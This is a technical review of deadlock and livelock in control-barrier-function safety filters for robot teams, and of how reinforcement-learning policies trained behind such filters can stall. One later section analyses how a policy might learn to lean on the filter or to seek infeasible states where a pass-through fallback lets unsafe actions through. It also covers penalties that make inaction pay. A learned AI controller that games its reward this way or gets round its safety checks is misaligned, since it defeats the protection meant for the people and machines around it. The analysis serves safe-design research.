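In the program of Reis and colleagues, a relaxed CLF condition pulls the robot down the slope of V, and the robot gets stuck where that slope leads straight into an obstacle. Their remedy replaces V(x) with V(Qx), where Q is a rotation about the goal. The program chooses the speed of this rotation together with the action. For a velocity-controlled robot, they measure how far the gradients of V and h are from being parallel with

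M = ½‖∇V‖² ‖∇h‖² sin²θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. They then use σ(h)(M − ε) as a second barrier function. Here ε is a small positive number, and the weight σ(h) fades far from the obstacle. Near the obstacle, the program therefore has to keep M at ε or above.

In the round-obstacle example with k = 6, M is zero where the robot stops behind the obstacle. With the paper's value of ε = 0.1, turning V by 0.8° is enough to satisfy the constraint there. If V stopped turning at that angle, the robot would slide only about 10 centimetres before stopping again. But the gradients are also parallel at the new stopping point, so V has to keep turning and the robot keeps sliding.

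The theorem shows that the safe set stays invariant and that no stopping points remain on its boundary if h is convex, g(x) has full rank and V is not the same in every direction. The last condition is needed because rotating ½‖x‖² leaves it unchanged. The theorem does not rule out stopping points away from the boundary or endless circling. In the simulations, which include two systems with drift, all plotted trajectories passed a round obstacle and reached the goal. Xue and Figueroa argue that the method remains prone to livelock around concave obstacles.

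The extra constraint can also make the program infeasible. It requires M to rise, but M depends on the square of sin θ, so when the gradients are exactly parallel, no action or rotation speed changes M at that instant. A practical fallback is to hold the robot still and turn V at a small constant speed until the program has a solution again. This is safe for a velocity-controlled robot among fixed obstacles, but a vehicle with momentum cannot stop instantly.

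### Rotating only when the risk is high

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, apply the same rotation to teams. They object that the original constraint makes robots start detours before they need to. Each robot therefore computes a risk R, the average over all other robots of −ḣ − αh, plus a constant. It converts R to a number between 0 and 1:

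ζ = 1/(1 + e^(−s(R − c)))

The constants s and c set how sharply the switch occurs and at what risk. When ζ is near 0, the robot follows its original V, and when ζ is near 1, it follows the rotated one. In the simulations, V is the squared distance to the goal, so rotating the state has the same effect as moving the goal along a circle around the origin, which does not help a robot whose goal is at the origin.

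Zhang and colleagues also multiply the constraint on M by ζ to switch it off when risk is low. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number does not change which actions satisfy it, so in exact arithmetic the constraint always applies. It disappears only when ζ is so small that the computer treats it as zero, and their argument relies on this limit of numerical precision.

Averaging the risk can hide a deadlock. Suppose two robots are at rest at their required distance of 1 metre, with α = 1. Each contributes zero to the other's risk. A third robot, parked 20 metres away, contributes −399 because h is a difference of squared distances. This lowers the average to about −200. Whether the switch still turns on depends on c, and a value of c that works for two robots may not work for three.

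Each robot needs the positions and velocities of all the others. The theorem states that trajectories are free of deadlock if M is not zero at the start, but its proof rules out only stops, so livelock remains possible. In a simulation where four robots had to swap places, they stalled with the ordinary program and reached their goals with either form of rotation, sooner with the adaptive one. In tests with up to 12 robots and ten trials per scenario, robots were closer to their goals after 500 time steps with the adaptive version than with the rotation constraint always active. Four wheeled robots also swapped places around a fixed obstacle in the laboratory.

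### Requiring motion along the obstacle

Xue and Figueroa add a constraint that a robot at rest cannot satisfy. In the version for obstacles of any shape, it reads

φ · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ ν

The direction φ runs along the obstacle's surface, and ν is a minimum speed in that direction. For a robot at rest, the left side is zero, which is below ν, so the robot cannot stop as long as this constraint applies and the program has a solution. The program keeps the original barrier condition, so the safety guarantee still holds.

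To choose φ, the software extends a straight line from the robot to the goal. If the line hits an obstacle, the software traces paths along the surface from that point, starting in several directions (left and right in the plane). It adds up the distance to the goal along each path and picks the direction with the lowest total. If the robot in front of the finite wall has a nominal velocity of 2 metres per second straight at the wall and ν = 1, then at the wall it moves sideways at 1 metre per second instead of stopping.

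The constraint stays active until the straight line to the goal is clear. Inside a U-shaped obstacle, this prevents the robot from turning back to the closed end as soon as the filter stops blocking it. But the traced path has to be long enough to reach the exit. If the software traces 3 metres and the exit is 5 metres away, both paths it compares end inside the obstacle.

Xue and Figueroa prove convergence to the goal for suitable values of ν and the barrier gain. They assume that the program has a solution, that the motors can independently control motion along φ and away from the obstacle, and that following φ shortens the remaining path at some minimum rate. The last assumption is almost enough by itself to rule out livelock. Whether it holds depends on how well the software traces the surface and predicts obstacle motion. The guarantee covers individual obstacles of any shape, but not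 mazes.

Requiring motion can make the program infeasible. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second has to retreat at 0.9 metres per second from a moving obstacle. With ν = 0.5, it would also have to move sideways at 0.5 metres per second, for a total speed of 1.03, which exceeds its limit. A second version, for star-shaped obstacles (those with an interior point from which every ray crosses the surface once), puts slack on the motion constraint only, so it has a solution whenever the ordinary CBF-QP does.

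### Results in a simulated hospital

Xue and Figueroa tested the first version in a simulated hospital with three nominal controllers. One drives straight toward the goal. The other two plan ahead. MPC optimizes a sequence of actions, and MPPI averages many random sequences. The table also includes an earlier filter that has a circulation constraint and treats the robot as if it could move in any direction. The last column gives the average number of time steps per run at which the program had no solution.

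| Nominal controller | Filter | Reached goal | Collided | Infeasible programs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to goal | CBF-QP | 75% | 25% | 16.2 |
| Straight to goal | Circulation | 90% | 15% | 21.9 |
| Straight to goal | Motion along obstacle | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MPC | None | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| MPC | CBF-QP | 15% | 10% | 8.4 |
| MPC | Circulation | 90% | 10% | 10.9 |
| MPC | Motion along obstacle | 100% | 0% | 0 |
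| MPPI | None | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| MPPI | CBF-QP | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| MPPI | Circulation | 55% | 45% | 19.8 |
| MPPI | Motion along obstacle | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The new constraint reduced infeasibility to zero, even though adding a constraint can only remove solutions at any single state. Xue and Figueroa explain that moving obstacles can approach or surround a stopped robot, which makes its optimization program more likely to become infeasible. A robot that keeps moving avoids many of these situations.

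Even without a filter, MPC and MPPI reached the goal in only 5 percent of runs, and most runs had no collision. Many of the failures with these planners therefore probably happened because the planner got stuck by itself, rather than because the filter caused a deadlock. The added constraint moved the robots anyway, since it applies whatever the nominal action is.

All the percentages are multiples of 5, which suggests 20 runs per row. With 20 independent runs, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent, but these runs differed only in the task and the robot's initial heading.

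In other hospital simulations, with a robot that can drive in any direction, the new filter completed every run in the three scenarios with concave obstacles, while the ordinary CBF-QP completed none. A real Fetch robot, which drives on two wheels, had to get past a person who tried to block its way in one test and leave a C-shaped enclosure in another. It never reached the goal with the CBF-QP. With the new constraint, it succeeded in all five runs of each test when the software traced paths in the plane. When the tracing also included the robot's heading, the robot failed once in the enclosure and took about twice as long there. No run ended in a collision.

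### The topological limit

A controller with no stopping points seems to contradict the result that no continuous controller can bring a robot safely to its goal from every starting position when there is an obstacle. Xue and Figueroa cite Koditschek and Rimon's related result that, apart from degenerate cases, a smooth motion field has at least as many undesired stopping points as separate obstacles.

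In the version for star-shaped obstacles, the robot can still stop at one point per obstacle, where the goal lies exactly behind the obstacle's reference point. This point is a saddle, so a small perturbation is enough to free the robot. The version for obstacles of any shape avoids the limit by giving up continuity. On the line directly behind a symmetric obstacle, the paths to the left and right are equally long, and the chosen direction jumps when the robot crosses this line.

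With a fixed obstacle, the jump is usually harmless, because moving left makes the left path shorter, so the robot keeps going left. A person who keeps stepping in front of the robot can make it switch sides repeatedly, which would produce livelock. The software can reduce this risk by predicting the person's motion, as Xue and Figueroa do, or by having the robot switch sides only when the other path is clearly shorter.

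### Turning a locked group

Grover and colleagues use the geometry of deadlock to resolve it without a central computer. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Each robot drives to its goal with its own CBF-QP until the robots are in deadlock.
2. The locked robots turn around one another and keep their separation constant.
3. When the robots no longer block one another, they return to their ordinary goal controllers.

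With two robots, the second step is compatible with the filters. Each robot moves at right angles to the line between them, so neither approaches the other. When three robots form a triangle, each moves at 60° to the line towards the neighbour ahead of it. At 0.2 metres per second, it approaches that neighbour at 0.1 metres per second, and the distance stays constant only because the neighbour moves away equally fast. A filter that gives each robot half the responsibility for avoiding a collision would forbid this motion.

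The triangle therefore has to turn without the individual filters, and its safety depends on all three robots keeping their movements synchronized. If one robot's wheels slip, the robot behind it gets closer. Avoiding a fourth robot or a wall requires a separate safeguard. The robots also have to agree when to start turning and in which direction, so it would be dangerous if only one of them falsely detected a deadlock.

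The turn has to be large enough to prevent another deadlock. Suppose two robots with equal controller gains start head-on, 1 metre apart, with their goals 4 metres apart. If they turn by at least 105° before they resume driving, the distance between them only grows, so they cannot deadlock again. After a smaller turn, they first move closer together, and the filters have to act again.

Grover and colleagues demonstrated the method with two and three robots, in simulation and on Khepera robots. Zhang and colleagues note that the method's theory covers at most three robots.

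### Preferences about who yields

Rostomyan and colleagues prevent deadlock by making robots unequal from the start. Their robots follow straight corridors through a shared conflict zone, and a central computer that knows every robot's state chooses all the accelerations in one program. The program penalizes departures from the nominal accelerations with weight ν. With weight 1 − ν, it adds a cost based on a yielding matrix, whose entries q₁₂ and q₂₁ express the preference between robots 1 and 2. For two robots this cost is, up to a constant,

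(q₁₂ + q₂₁)u₁u₂ − b(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂)

where b is the maximum braking. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the second term makes it cheaper for robot 1 to accelerate more than robot 2, so robot 2 yields.

In one simulation, ν is 0.9 and the two preferences are 2 and 1. The program gives the robots nearly equal initial accelerations of 3.0 and 2.9 metres per second squared, so they separate mainly near the zone. In another, ν is 0.1 and the preferences are 0.1 and 0.05. The initial accelerations are then 3.0 and 0.8 metres per second squared, and the yielding robot enters the zone much later.

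The guarantee requires every nominal controller to command forward acceleration at standstill, and at least one robot to have priority over all the others. The barrier function depends on each robot's stopping distance, which hardly changes when a stationary robot begins to move. At zero speed, the barrier condition therefore does not depend on the accelerations, and only the objective determines them. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the objective then makes at least one robot accelerate, so the robots can never all stand still before one has cleared the zone.

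A barrier condition without acceleration terms cannot correct a robot that has stopped slightly inside the safety margin. The optimization program therefore needs slack, and the designer has to widen the margin to absorb it.

In simulations with two robots starting 30 metres from the centre, swapping the preferences swapped the order in which the robots crossed. When the robot with priority broke down 10 metres from the centre, the other went first, whereas a fixed crossing order would have left it waiting. Rostomyan and colleagues did not simulate larger teams, although their theorem covers any number of robots.

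### Letting small differences decide the order

In Sinhmar and colleagues' method, each robot keeps to its planned path and changes only its speed. It measures the positions and velocities of nearby robots and calculates when each would enter and leave the stretch where two paths come too close. The method needs no central computer, messages between robots or preassigned priorities.

This stretch extends d/sin β to either side of the crossing point, where d is the required distance and β is the angle between the paths. If d is 1 metre and the paths cross at a right angle, the stretch is 2 metres long. Suppose two robots drive at 1 metre per second and would enter after 5 and 5.5 seconds. The first leaves after 7 seconds, so their times there would overlap. If the second slows to about 0.79 metres per second, it enters just as the first leaves.

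Each robot stores its tendency to speed up or slow down as a number z, which changes according to

τż = −ρz + tanh(a·e)

The first term makes z decay to zero. The evidence e is positive if the robot would arrive first and negative if it would arrive later, with more weight on urgent conflicts. The attention a grows with the magnitude of z. When two robots would arrive at the same time, e is zero and neither changes speed. If z then becomes slightly positive for one and slightly negative for the other, their speeds change, their arrival times separate, and e reinforces the difference.

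Whether the difference grows depends on λ, which measures how strongly such changes in z alter the evidence. The undecided state is unstable when a₀λ > ρ, where a₀ is the attention at rest. Sinhmar and colleagues tune the parameters so that weak conflicts stay below this threshold and urgent ones exceed it. Small differences in timing thus break the deadlock, and the robots do not have to detect it first. Once the conflict is over, z decays and the robots return to their normal speeds.

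This controller replaces a CBF filter, so its safety needs a separate proof. Sinhmar and colleagues prove that robots keep the required distance and resolve all conflicts in finite time, without deadlock or livelock. The proof assumes that every robot uses the controller, senses the others early enough, tracks its commanded speed within known limits and can resolve its conflicts by changing speed.

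The proof excludes head-on encounters. As β approaches zero, the contested stretch grows without bound. Two robots on the same line cannot pass each other by changing speed, so they need new paths.

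## How a policy trained behind a filter can learn to stall

The methods for escaping deadlock mostly take the controller as given, but if the controller is a learned policy, its training may be part of the problem. Action aliasing can prevent the learning algorithm from distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Engineers often respond by penalizing the policy whenever the filter intervenes, but this penalty can make standing still more rewarding than moving.

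### Many nominal actions, one executed action

Markgraf and colleagues prove exactly which nominal actions a projection filter maps to the same safe action. If the safe actions form a convex set, the filter sends an unsafe action to the nearest point on the set's boundary. All unsafe actions that lie outward from that point at right angles to the boundary end up there.

Suppose a velocity-controlled robot in a plane is half a metre from a wall, with α = 1, and proposes 2 metres per second towards the wall and 0.3 sideways. The filter executes 0.5 towards the wall and 0.3 sideways. Changing the 2 to a 3 has no effect, while any change to the sideways velocity passes through in full. In general, if one constraint is active and n is the unit vector at right angles to its boundary, a small change δ in the nominal action changes the executed action by

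δ − (n · δ)n

One active constraint therefore removes the learning signal in one direction. The robot stuck in front of a finite wall can still learn that moving sideways leads round the end. A reward for straight-line progress may discourage this at first, because it takes the robot further from the goal.

For motion in a plane, two constraints with different directions remove the whole signal. Suppose a robot in the locked triangle proposes to move at 1 metre per second towards the centre, and the filter cancels any proposal within 30° of that direction. Training adds independent random noise to each component of the proposal so that the policy explores. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, fewer than one proposal in a million moves the robot. At 0.2, about one in 80 does, but a single step of movement may be too small to affect the return noticeably.

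Proposing zero velocity has the same effect as any other proposal that leaves the robot locked. A policy could drift towards zero, but aliasing alone does not favor zero over those other proposals.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

How much of the signal remains depends on where the training algorithm places the filter. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two placements for policies that output a single action for each state. The algorithm improves such a policy by following the slope of the critic's estimates.

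If the filter is part of the environment, the critic evaluates nominal actions. Nominal actions that the filter maps to the same executed action have equal returns, so a perfect critic would be flat in the direction the filter removes. A real critic has errors, which may happen to create a useful slope in that direction. If the filter is the policy's last layer, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and the gradient has to pass back through the projection. The projection's derivative is zero in the removed direction, however accurate the critic is.

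Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both designs, but training did not always come close to it. They tested a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a point robot finding a short path around obstacles. With TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, the two designs performed about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, the filter worked better as part of the environment, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. With A2C, which samples actions at random and evaluates them by the returns that follow, both designs produce identical updates.

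These experiments measured return, so they show that aliasing can harm learning but not that any machine learned to stand still.

### When standing still pays

The usual fix is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the nominal and executed actions, so that a very unsafe proposal is penalized more than a slightly unsafe one. But the penalty also lowers the return of every route on which the filter intervenes.

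Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching its goal after 300 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted reward is 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.49. On the way, the robot has to squeeze past another robot, and the filter intervenes in each of the first 20 steps. If each intervention carries a penalty of 0.05, the discounted penalties total 0.91, and the return for going to the goal is −0.42. Standing still has a return of 0, so it is the better choice. If the penalty is 0.02, the total is only 0.36, and going to the goal is better, with a return of 0.13.

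| Penalty per step | Discount factor | Steps to goal | Present value of goal | Cost of penalties | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 300 | 0.49 | 0 | Go |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Go |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.91 | Stand still |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 200 | 1.34 | 0.91 | Go |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 300 | 2.22 | 0.95 | Go |

The break-even penalty in the original example is about 0.027 per step. A penalty that is harmless for nearby goals can be too high for distant ones, because discounting shrinks the reward for arriving much more than it shrinks the early penalties.

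The robot's third option is to propose the filtered action itself. A projection leaves an already safe action unchanged, so the robot would move as before, incur no penalty and keep the full 0.49. As long as the program always has a solution, an intervention penalty cannot lower the best achievable return. It can cause stalling only if the policy cannot produce the filtered actions or training fails to find a policy that proposes them.

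Random exploration is one obstacle. Suppose the penalty equals the size of the correction in metres per second, and the policy's average proposal lies exactly on the boundary of the safe set. Exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 metres per second then adds an average penalty of 0.05 per step, the amount that made standing still worthwhile. The policy can reduce this to about 0.01 by aiming 0.125 metres per second inside the boundary, but that slows the robot down.

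Gadipudi and colleagues analyse a filter that jointly corrects the velocities of a team of robots. When the constraint between two robots is active, the correction to one also depends on the velocity the other proposes. A policy that does not observe its neighbour's proposal cannot predict the correction exactly, however long it trains. It can avoid the penalty by keeping far enough away that nothing the neighbour proposes would trigger the filter, but in a crowded space this may mean waiting.

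A third difficulty arises in deadlock, when several constraints hold a robot at rest. Small changes in the nominal action then affect the penalty but not the task reward. Because the executed action is zero, the penalty is smallest when the nominal action is also zero, so the only remaining learning signal pushes the policy towards zero. A robot that was deadlocked with a nominal velocity of 1 metre per second would then appear in the log as stalled.

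Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues suggest that penalties help some tasks and hurt others. With A2C, penalties clearly improved performance on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, where the goal is a safe resting state, but slightly worsened the point robot's navigation, where the best path runs close to the obstacles. With TD3 and the filter treated as part of the environment, large penalties sharply reduced performance on the pendulum.

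### The theorem against stalling

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that training behind a perfect filter can still lead to the best safe policy if the policy later runs with the same filter. This theorem is the strongest reason to doubt that filters cause stalling.

A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and turns every unsafe action into a safe one, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Choosing the best nominal action therefore amounts to choosing the best safe action. The equations that define the optimal return are the same with the filter as for a policy restricted to safe actions, and they have only one solution, so the two optimal returns are equal.

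A similar argument works for a stricter filter, such as a CBF-QP with a low barrier gain, if the filter does not change over time and its quadratic program always has a solution. Training can then reach the best return possible with the actions the filter allows. That return may be lower because the filter forbids some safe actions, but standing still is still not optimal when a permitted route would give a higher return.

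The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the viability kernel and that the environment, the filter and the reward do not change over time. The reward must be bounded and depend only on the state and the executed action. The training algorithm must also converge, which usually requires it to keep trying enough different actions in enough different states.

Infeasibility violates the assumption of a perfect filter. Inside the viability kernel a safe action always exists, so a filter is not perfect if its optimization program has no solution there. Outside the kernel, the theorem does not apply. In both cases, what the policy learns depends on the fallback.

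A robot can deadlock even when the filter satisfies every assumption. A perfect filter will still stop a robot that keeps driving straight at a wall, and the theorem shows only that a better nominal action exists. The more likely problem is exploration. A deadlocked robot keeps revisiting one state, and in the triangle with little noise, the policy might never propose the action that would free it during training. In a team, the environment also changes as the other robots learn, so the theorem does not directly cover robots that train separately.

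An intervention penalty violates the condition that the reward depend only on the executed action. The best achievable return is unchanged, for the reason given above, but the theorem does not establish how easily an algorithm will find a policy that attains it.

The paper's experiments support the theorem in two tasks with a simulated wheeled car. In one, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other, circle quickly inside a square wall. With a filter that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each action, the car had no safety violations in five training runs per task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of training without a filter. The paper used no intervention penalty, and its filters switched to a fallback policy instead of projecting the action. The goal task is a mild test for stalling, because the car could often take the shortest path without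 intervention.

### Nine ways to train a team of drones

Choi and colleagues provide more direct evidence about penalties. They trained policies for simulated drones in nine ways and tested each with the safety filter on, using four random seeds and 25 episodes per seed. In the first scenario, four drones each had two waypoints to reach. In the second, six drones each had three waypoints and shared the first two. A conflict is a recorded moment when a drone has more than one neighbour within its potential conflict range of 1 metre.

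| Training | Waypoints reached, of 2 | Conflicts | Waypoints reached, of 3 | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 1.62 | 8.7% | 2.11 | 21.9% |
| Filter from the start, no penalty | 1.58 | 7.2% | 2.20 | 17.1% |
| Filter introduced gradually, no penalty | 1.75 | 5.3% | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Gradual filter, penalty on interventions | 1.26 | 2.7% | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Gradual filter, penalty on crowding (proposed) | 1.78 | 5.4% | 2.42 | 15.1% |

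Method 8 in the paper's Appendix C, whose penalty equaled the distance between the proposed and filtered actions, had the fewest conflicts but also reached the fewest waypoints in both scenarios. The policy in the third row differs from it only in having no penalty, so the penalty probably caused the drop from 1.75 waypoints to 1.26. That drop is more than twice the standard deviation reported for either method. Choi and colleagues say they tuned the weight of each penalty carefully, so an obviously excessive weight is unlikely to explain the drop.

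This result fits the argument about penalties, but it does not show that the drones stopped moving. They still reached 63 percent of their waypoints in the first scenario. A drone that slows down near others, takes long detours or waits for a gap would also reach fewer waypoints and cause fewer conflicts. The paper does not report the speeds or nominal actions that would distinguish these explanations.

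The filter alone did not have this effect. Drones trained behind the filter from the start did about as well as those trained without it, and drones introduced to the filter gradually did better than both groups. Choi and colleagues claim that training with the filter consistently improves every metric, but their table has small exceptions. In the first scenario, for example, the average travel time with the crowding penalty was 17.73 seconds without the filter and 17.81 with it.

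### Teams that reached almost no goals

Gadipudi and colleagues report the most extreme lack of progress, in a comparison that includes an adaptation of *CBF-RL*. *CBF-RL* trains a policy behind a filter, with an added reward for respecting the barrier condition, and then removes the filter. It demonstrates this with single robots, including a humanoid that climbs stairs. Gadipudi and colleagues applied the same kind of reward to teams and tested the resulting policies without a filter in 300 episodes per setting. The table gives the results for robots that sensed only their surroundings.

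| Robots and obstacles | Velocity control: episodes with a collision | Velocity control: robots reaching goal | Acceleration control: episodes with a collision | Acceleration control: robots reaching goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0% | 99.3% | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 5.7% | 37.7% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 4.7% | 0% | 44.0% | 11.4% |

In tests without a filter, three velocity-controlled robots among four obstacles avoided collisions in more than 95 percent of episodes, but none reached its goal. Infeasibility and deadlock cannot explain this result because no filter was active. The policy itself did not propose actions that led to the goal. When Gadipudi and colleagues left the training filter on, teams trained this way still reached only 0 to 13 percent of their goals with four obstacles.

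The added reward term is the likely cause. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained acceleration-controlled robots with the same algorithm and filter but without that term. In the hardest setting, these robots all reached their goals, though 98.3 percent of episodes had a collision once the filter was off. The researchers explain that the term penalizes approaching any constraint, and every route through a crowded crossing approaches one.

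A rough calculation shows that the penalties were large enough to encourage stalling. In the training layout, a velocity-controlled robot crosses 8 metres at up to 2 metres per second along each axis. A straight crossing along one axis would take about 80 steps and earn a goal reward of 438, which is worth 196 at the start when discounted by 0.99 per step. At the weight used, the intervention part of the penalty can reach 3 per step, or up to 166 over 80 steps when discounted the same way. The barrier-violation part is added to that. An untrained policy that triggers the filter at nearly every step could therefore do better by not crossing. A policy that had learned to propose the filtered actions would avoid most of this penalty, as in the toy example.

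The choice of penalty weight probably made the stalling worse. Gadipudi and colleagues tried weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 with one seed each and chose 3 because it gave the fewest collisions. Selecting for few collisions favours policies that attempt little. A lower weight might have let more robots through, so the comparison does not show that every penalty of this kind stops a team.

The paper does not report whether the robots stood still. Three robots start almost 7 metres apart and the obstacles are fixed, so at least one robot must have moved in each episode with a collision. The others may have hovered near their starting points, circled or retreated into open space. The results are good evidence that a team can learn not to make progress, which is stalling in the broad sense, but showing that the robots had learned to stop would require a plot of their speeds.

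Kim's crowd trials are a partial counterexample. No robot ran out of time, even when its policy was trained with a barrier penalty. Standing still was a poor option because the moving obstacles could hit a stationary robot.

### The opposite lesson: relying on the filter

Without an intervention penalty, a policy may learn to rely on the filter for safety. For example, the robots that reached every goal but collided in 98.3 percent of episodes had trained with a filter that corrected their dangerous proposals, so those proposals never led to a collision during training. In this experiment, aliasing alone therefore made the robots reckless, and the penalty caused the lack of progress.

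Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined this dependence on a larger scale in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (run time assurance is an aerospace term for safety filtering). They trained 880 agents with two learning algorithms, four types of filter and several ways of combining penalties with corrected actions, using ten random seeds per combination. They then tested the final policies with and without the filter, and concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it.

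They also found that learning worked best with filters that check a predefined safe set and switch to a backup controller when the machine is about to leave it. This is surprising if aliasing is the main obstacle, because a switching filter replaces every unsafe proposal in a given state with the same backup action, which makes even more actions equivalent than a projection does. Other differences between the filters may matter more, such as how close to the boundary they let the machine go.

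A policy might not only depend on the filter but also seek out states where the filter stops constraining its actions. If the fallback is to pass the policy's action through unchanged, and a shortcut leads through states where the program is infeasible, the policy could benefit from making it infeasible.

Suppose a shortcut reduces the trip in the toy example from 300 steps to 200, which raises the present value of the goal from 0.49 to 1.34. A crash on the shortcut would come at step 50 and cost 10, or 6.05 after discounting. If p is the probability of a crash, the shortcut pays when

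(1 − p) × 1.34 − p × 6.05 > 0.49

This holds for any p below about 11 percent. If the designer left crashes out of the reward because the filter was supposed to prevent them, the shortcut would be worth taking at much higher risks too. The proof of the optimality theorem helps explain why. Training finds the best policy among all the actions the filter can output, and with pass-through these include unsafe ones.

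Slack with a squared penalty creates a weaker form of the same incentive, because a policy can shift the executed action by proposing a more extreme one. A braking fallback has the opposite effect. Braking in infeasible states delays a policy that is rewarded for finishing quickly, so the policy may learn to avoid crowded places altogether.

None of the experiments above shows that a policy learned to exploit a fallback. Gadipudi and colleagues used slack but recorded no collisions during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports some violations with a second filter, which was based on a learned safety value. It attributes them to errors in that value and does not test whether the policy learned to cause them. To test for exploitation, researchers could train the same policy with two different fallbacks and compare how often each run reaches states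 where the program has no solution.

### Introducing the filter late

Choi and colleagues train without a filter or penalties for the first half of the training steps, so the drones first learn to reach their waypoints. They then switch on the filter with a required separation of zero and gradually increase it to half a metre. By the time the filter intervenes often, the policy has already learned which movements earn rewards.

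This schedule raised the number of waypoints reached in the four-drone scenario from 1.58 to 1.75, compared with a filter that was active from the start. In a third scenario, with three drones and three waypoints each, the number rose from 2.17 to 2.78 and the average travel time fell from 18.8 to 16.1 seconds. The schedule requires a simulator because drones that train without a filter will collide.

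Leaving the filter out of training completely can cause delays when the filter is used later. In a flight with three real drones, a policy trained without the filter took 25.3 seconds to complete the course with the filter on, compared with 13.0 seconds for the policy trained with Choi and colleagues' full method. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing it, and the drone had to come round again.

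### Penalizing crowding instead of interventions

Their method also replaces the intervention penalty with one that applies only when a drone has more than one neighbour within the potential conflict range and at least one of them is getting closer. For each of these neighbours, the penalty is the depth of intrusion into the range multiplied by its distance and closing speed.

For example, with a range of 1 metre and two neighbours, each 0.8 metres away and approaching at 0.5 metres per second, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 for each neighbour, or 0.16 in total. If one neighbour leaves the range, the penalty drops to zero, even if the filter is still correcting the drone's actions to avoid the other. The drone can therefore pass close to a single neighbour without a penalty, which reduces the incentive to wait.

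In the drone simulations, the crowding penalty made little difference when added to the gradual filter. The number of waypoints rose slightly in the first two scenarios and fell from 2.78 to 2.71 in the third. The difference was much larger for simulated air taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where eight vehicles merged into a single corridor in one scenario and 16 flew along two crossing corridors in the other. Choi and colleagues ran 25 episodes for each method.

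| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Gradual filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Gradual filter, crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The crowding penalty shortened the average trip by 27 percent in the merging scenario and 15 percent in the crossing one, compared with the gradual filter alone. These vehicles cannot stop, so the time saved came from shorter detours or faster flight. The results show that a well-chosen penalty can reduce both delays and near-collisions, but they do not show whether it reduces stalling.

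### Learning from executed actions

Gadipudi and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, a method originally designed for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. The critic learns only the returns of executed actions, so training never requires it to rate nominal actions, including unsafe ones whose consequences the filter hid. The policy learns to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on those that led to better results than expected.

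With the filter removed, this change alone reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 98.3 to 8.0 percent in their hardest setting, and 99.9 percent of the robots still reached their goals. Adding training examples from artificial near-collision states eliminated the remaining collisions, but only 93.4 percent of the robots then reached their goals. The researchers say that these robots wait at narrow gaps, and that even the filter they learn from gets only 95 percent of robots to their goals in such scenes. With three robots, giving the reward more weight relative to imitation raised the share reaching their goals to 97.9 percent, still without collisions, but with 16 robots it increased the share of episodes with a collision from 7 to 36 percent.

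Imitating executed actions could teach a robot to stall. The executed action in a deadlock is always zero, so if the recorded data contain many deadlocks, the policy has no better action to imitate in those states. The training method of Gadipudi and colleagues would strengthen this effect, because it gives up to six times as much weight to steps where the filter made a large correction. To counteract it, they replace the policy's proposals with goal-directed ones 30 percent of the time, so that the data still include successful trips. The controller that provides the near-collision examples also has a sideways component to prevent deadlock.

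Some researchers instead keep the intervention penalty out of the estimate of future returns by adding the squared distance between the nominal and filtered actions directly to the policy's training loss. Markgraf and colleagues compared this with a critic that adds up future penalties. It worked better for a point robot among obstacles and worse on the other three tasks. The loss depends only on the current step, so it doesn't penalize a route for later interventions. In a deadlock it still pushes the proposed action towards zero, so the robot needs another way to get free.
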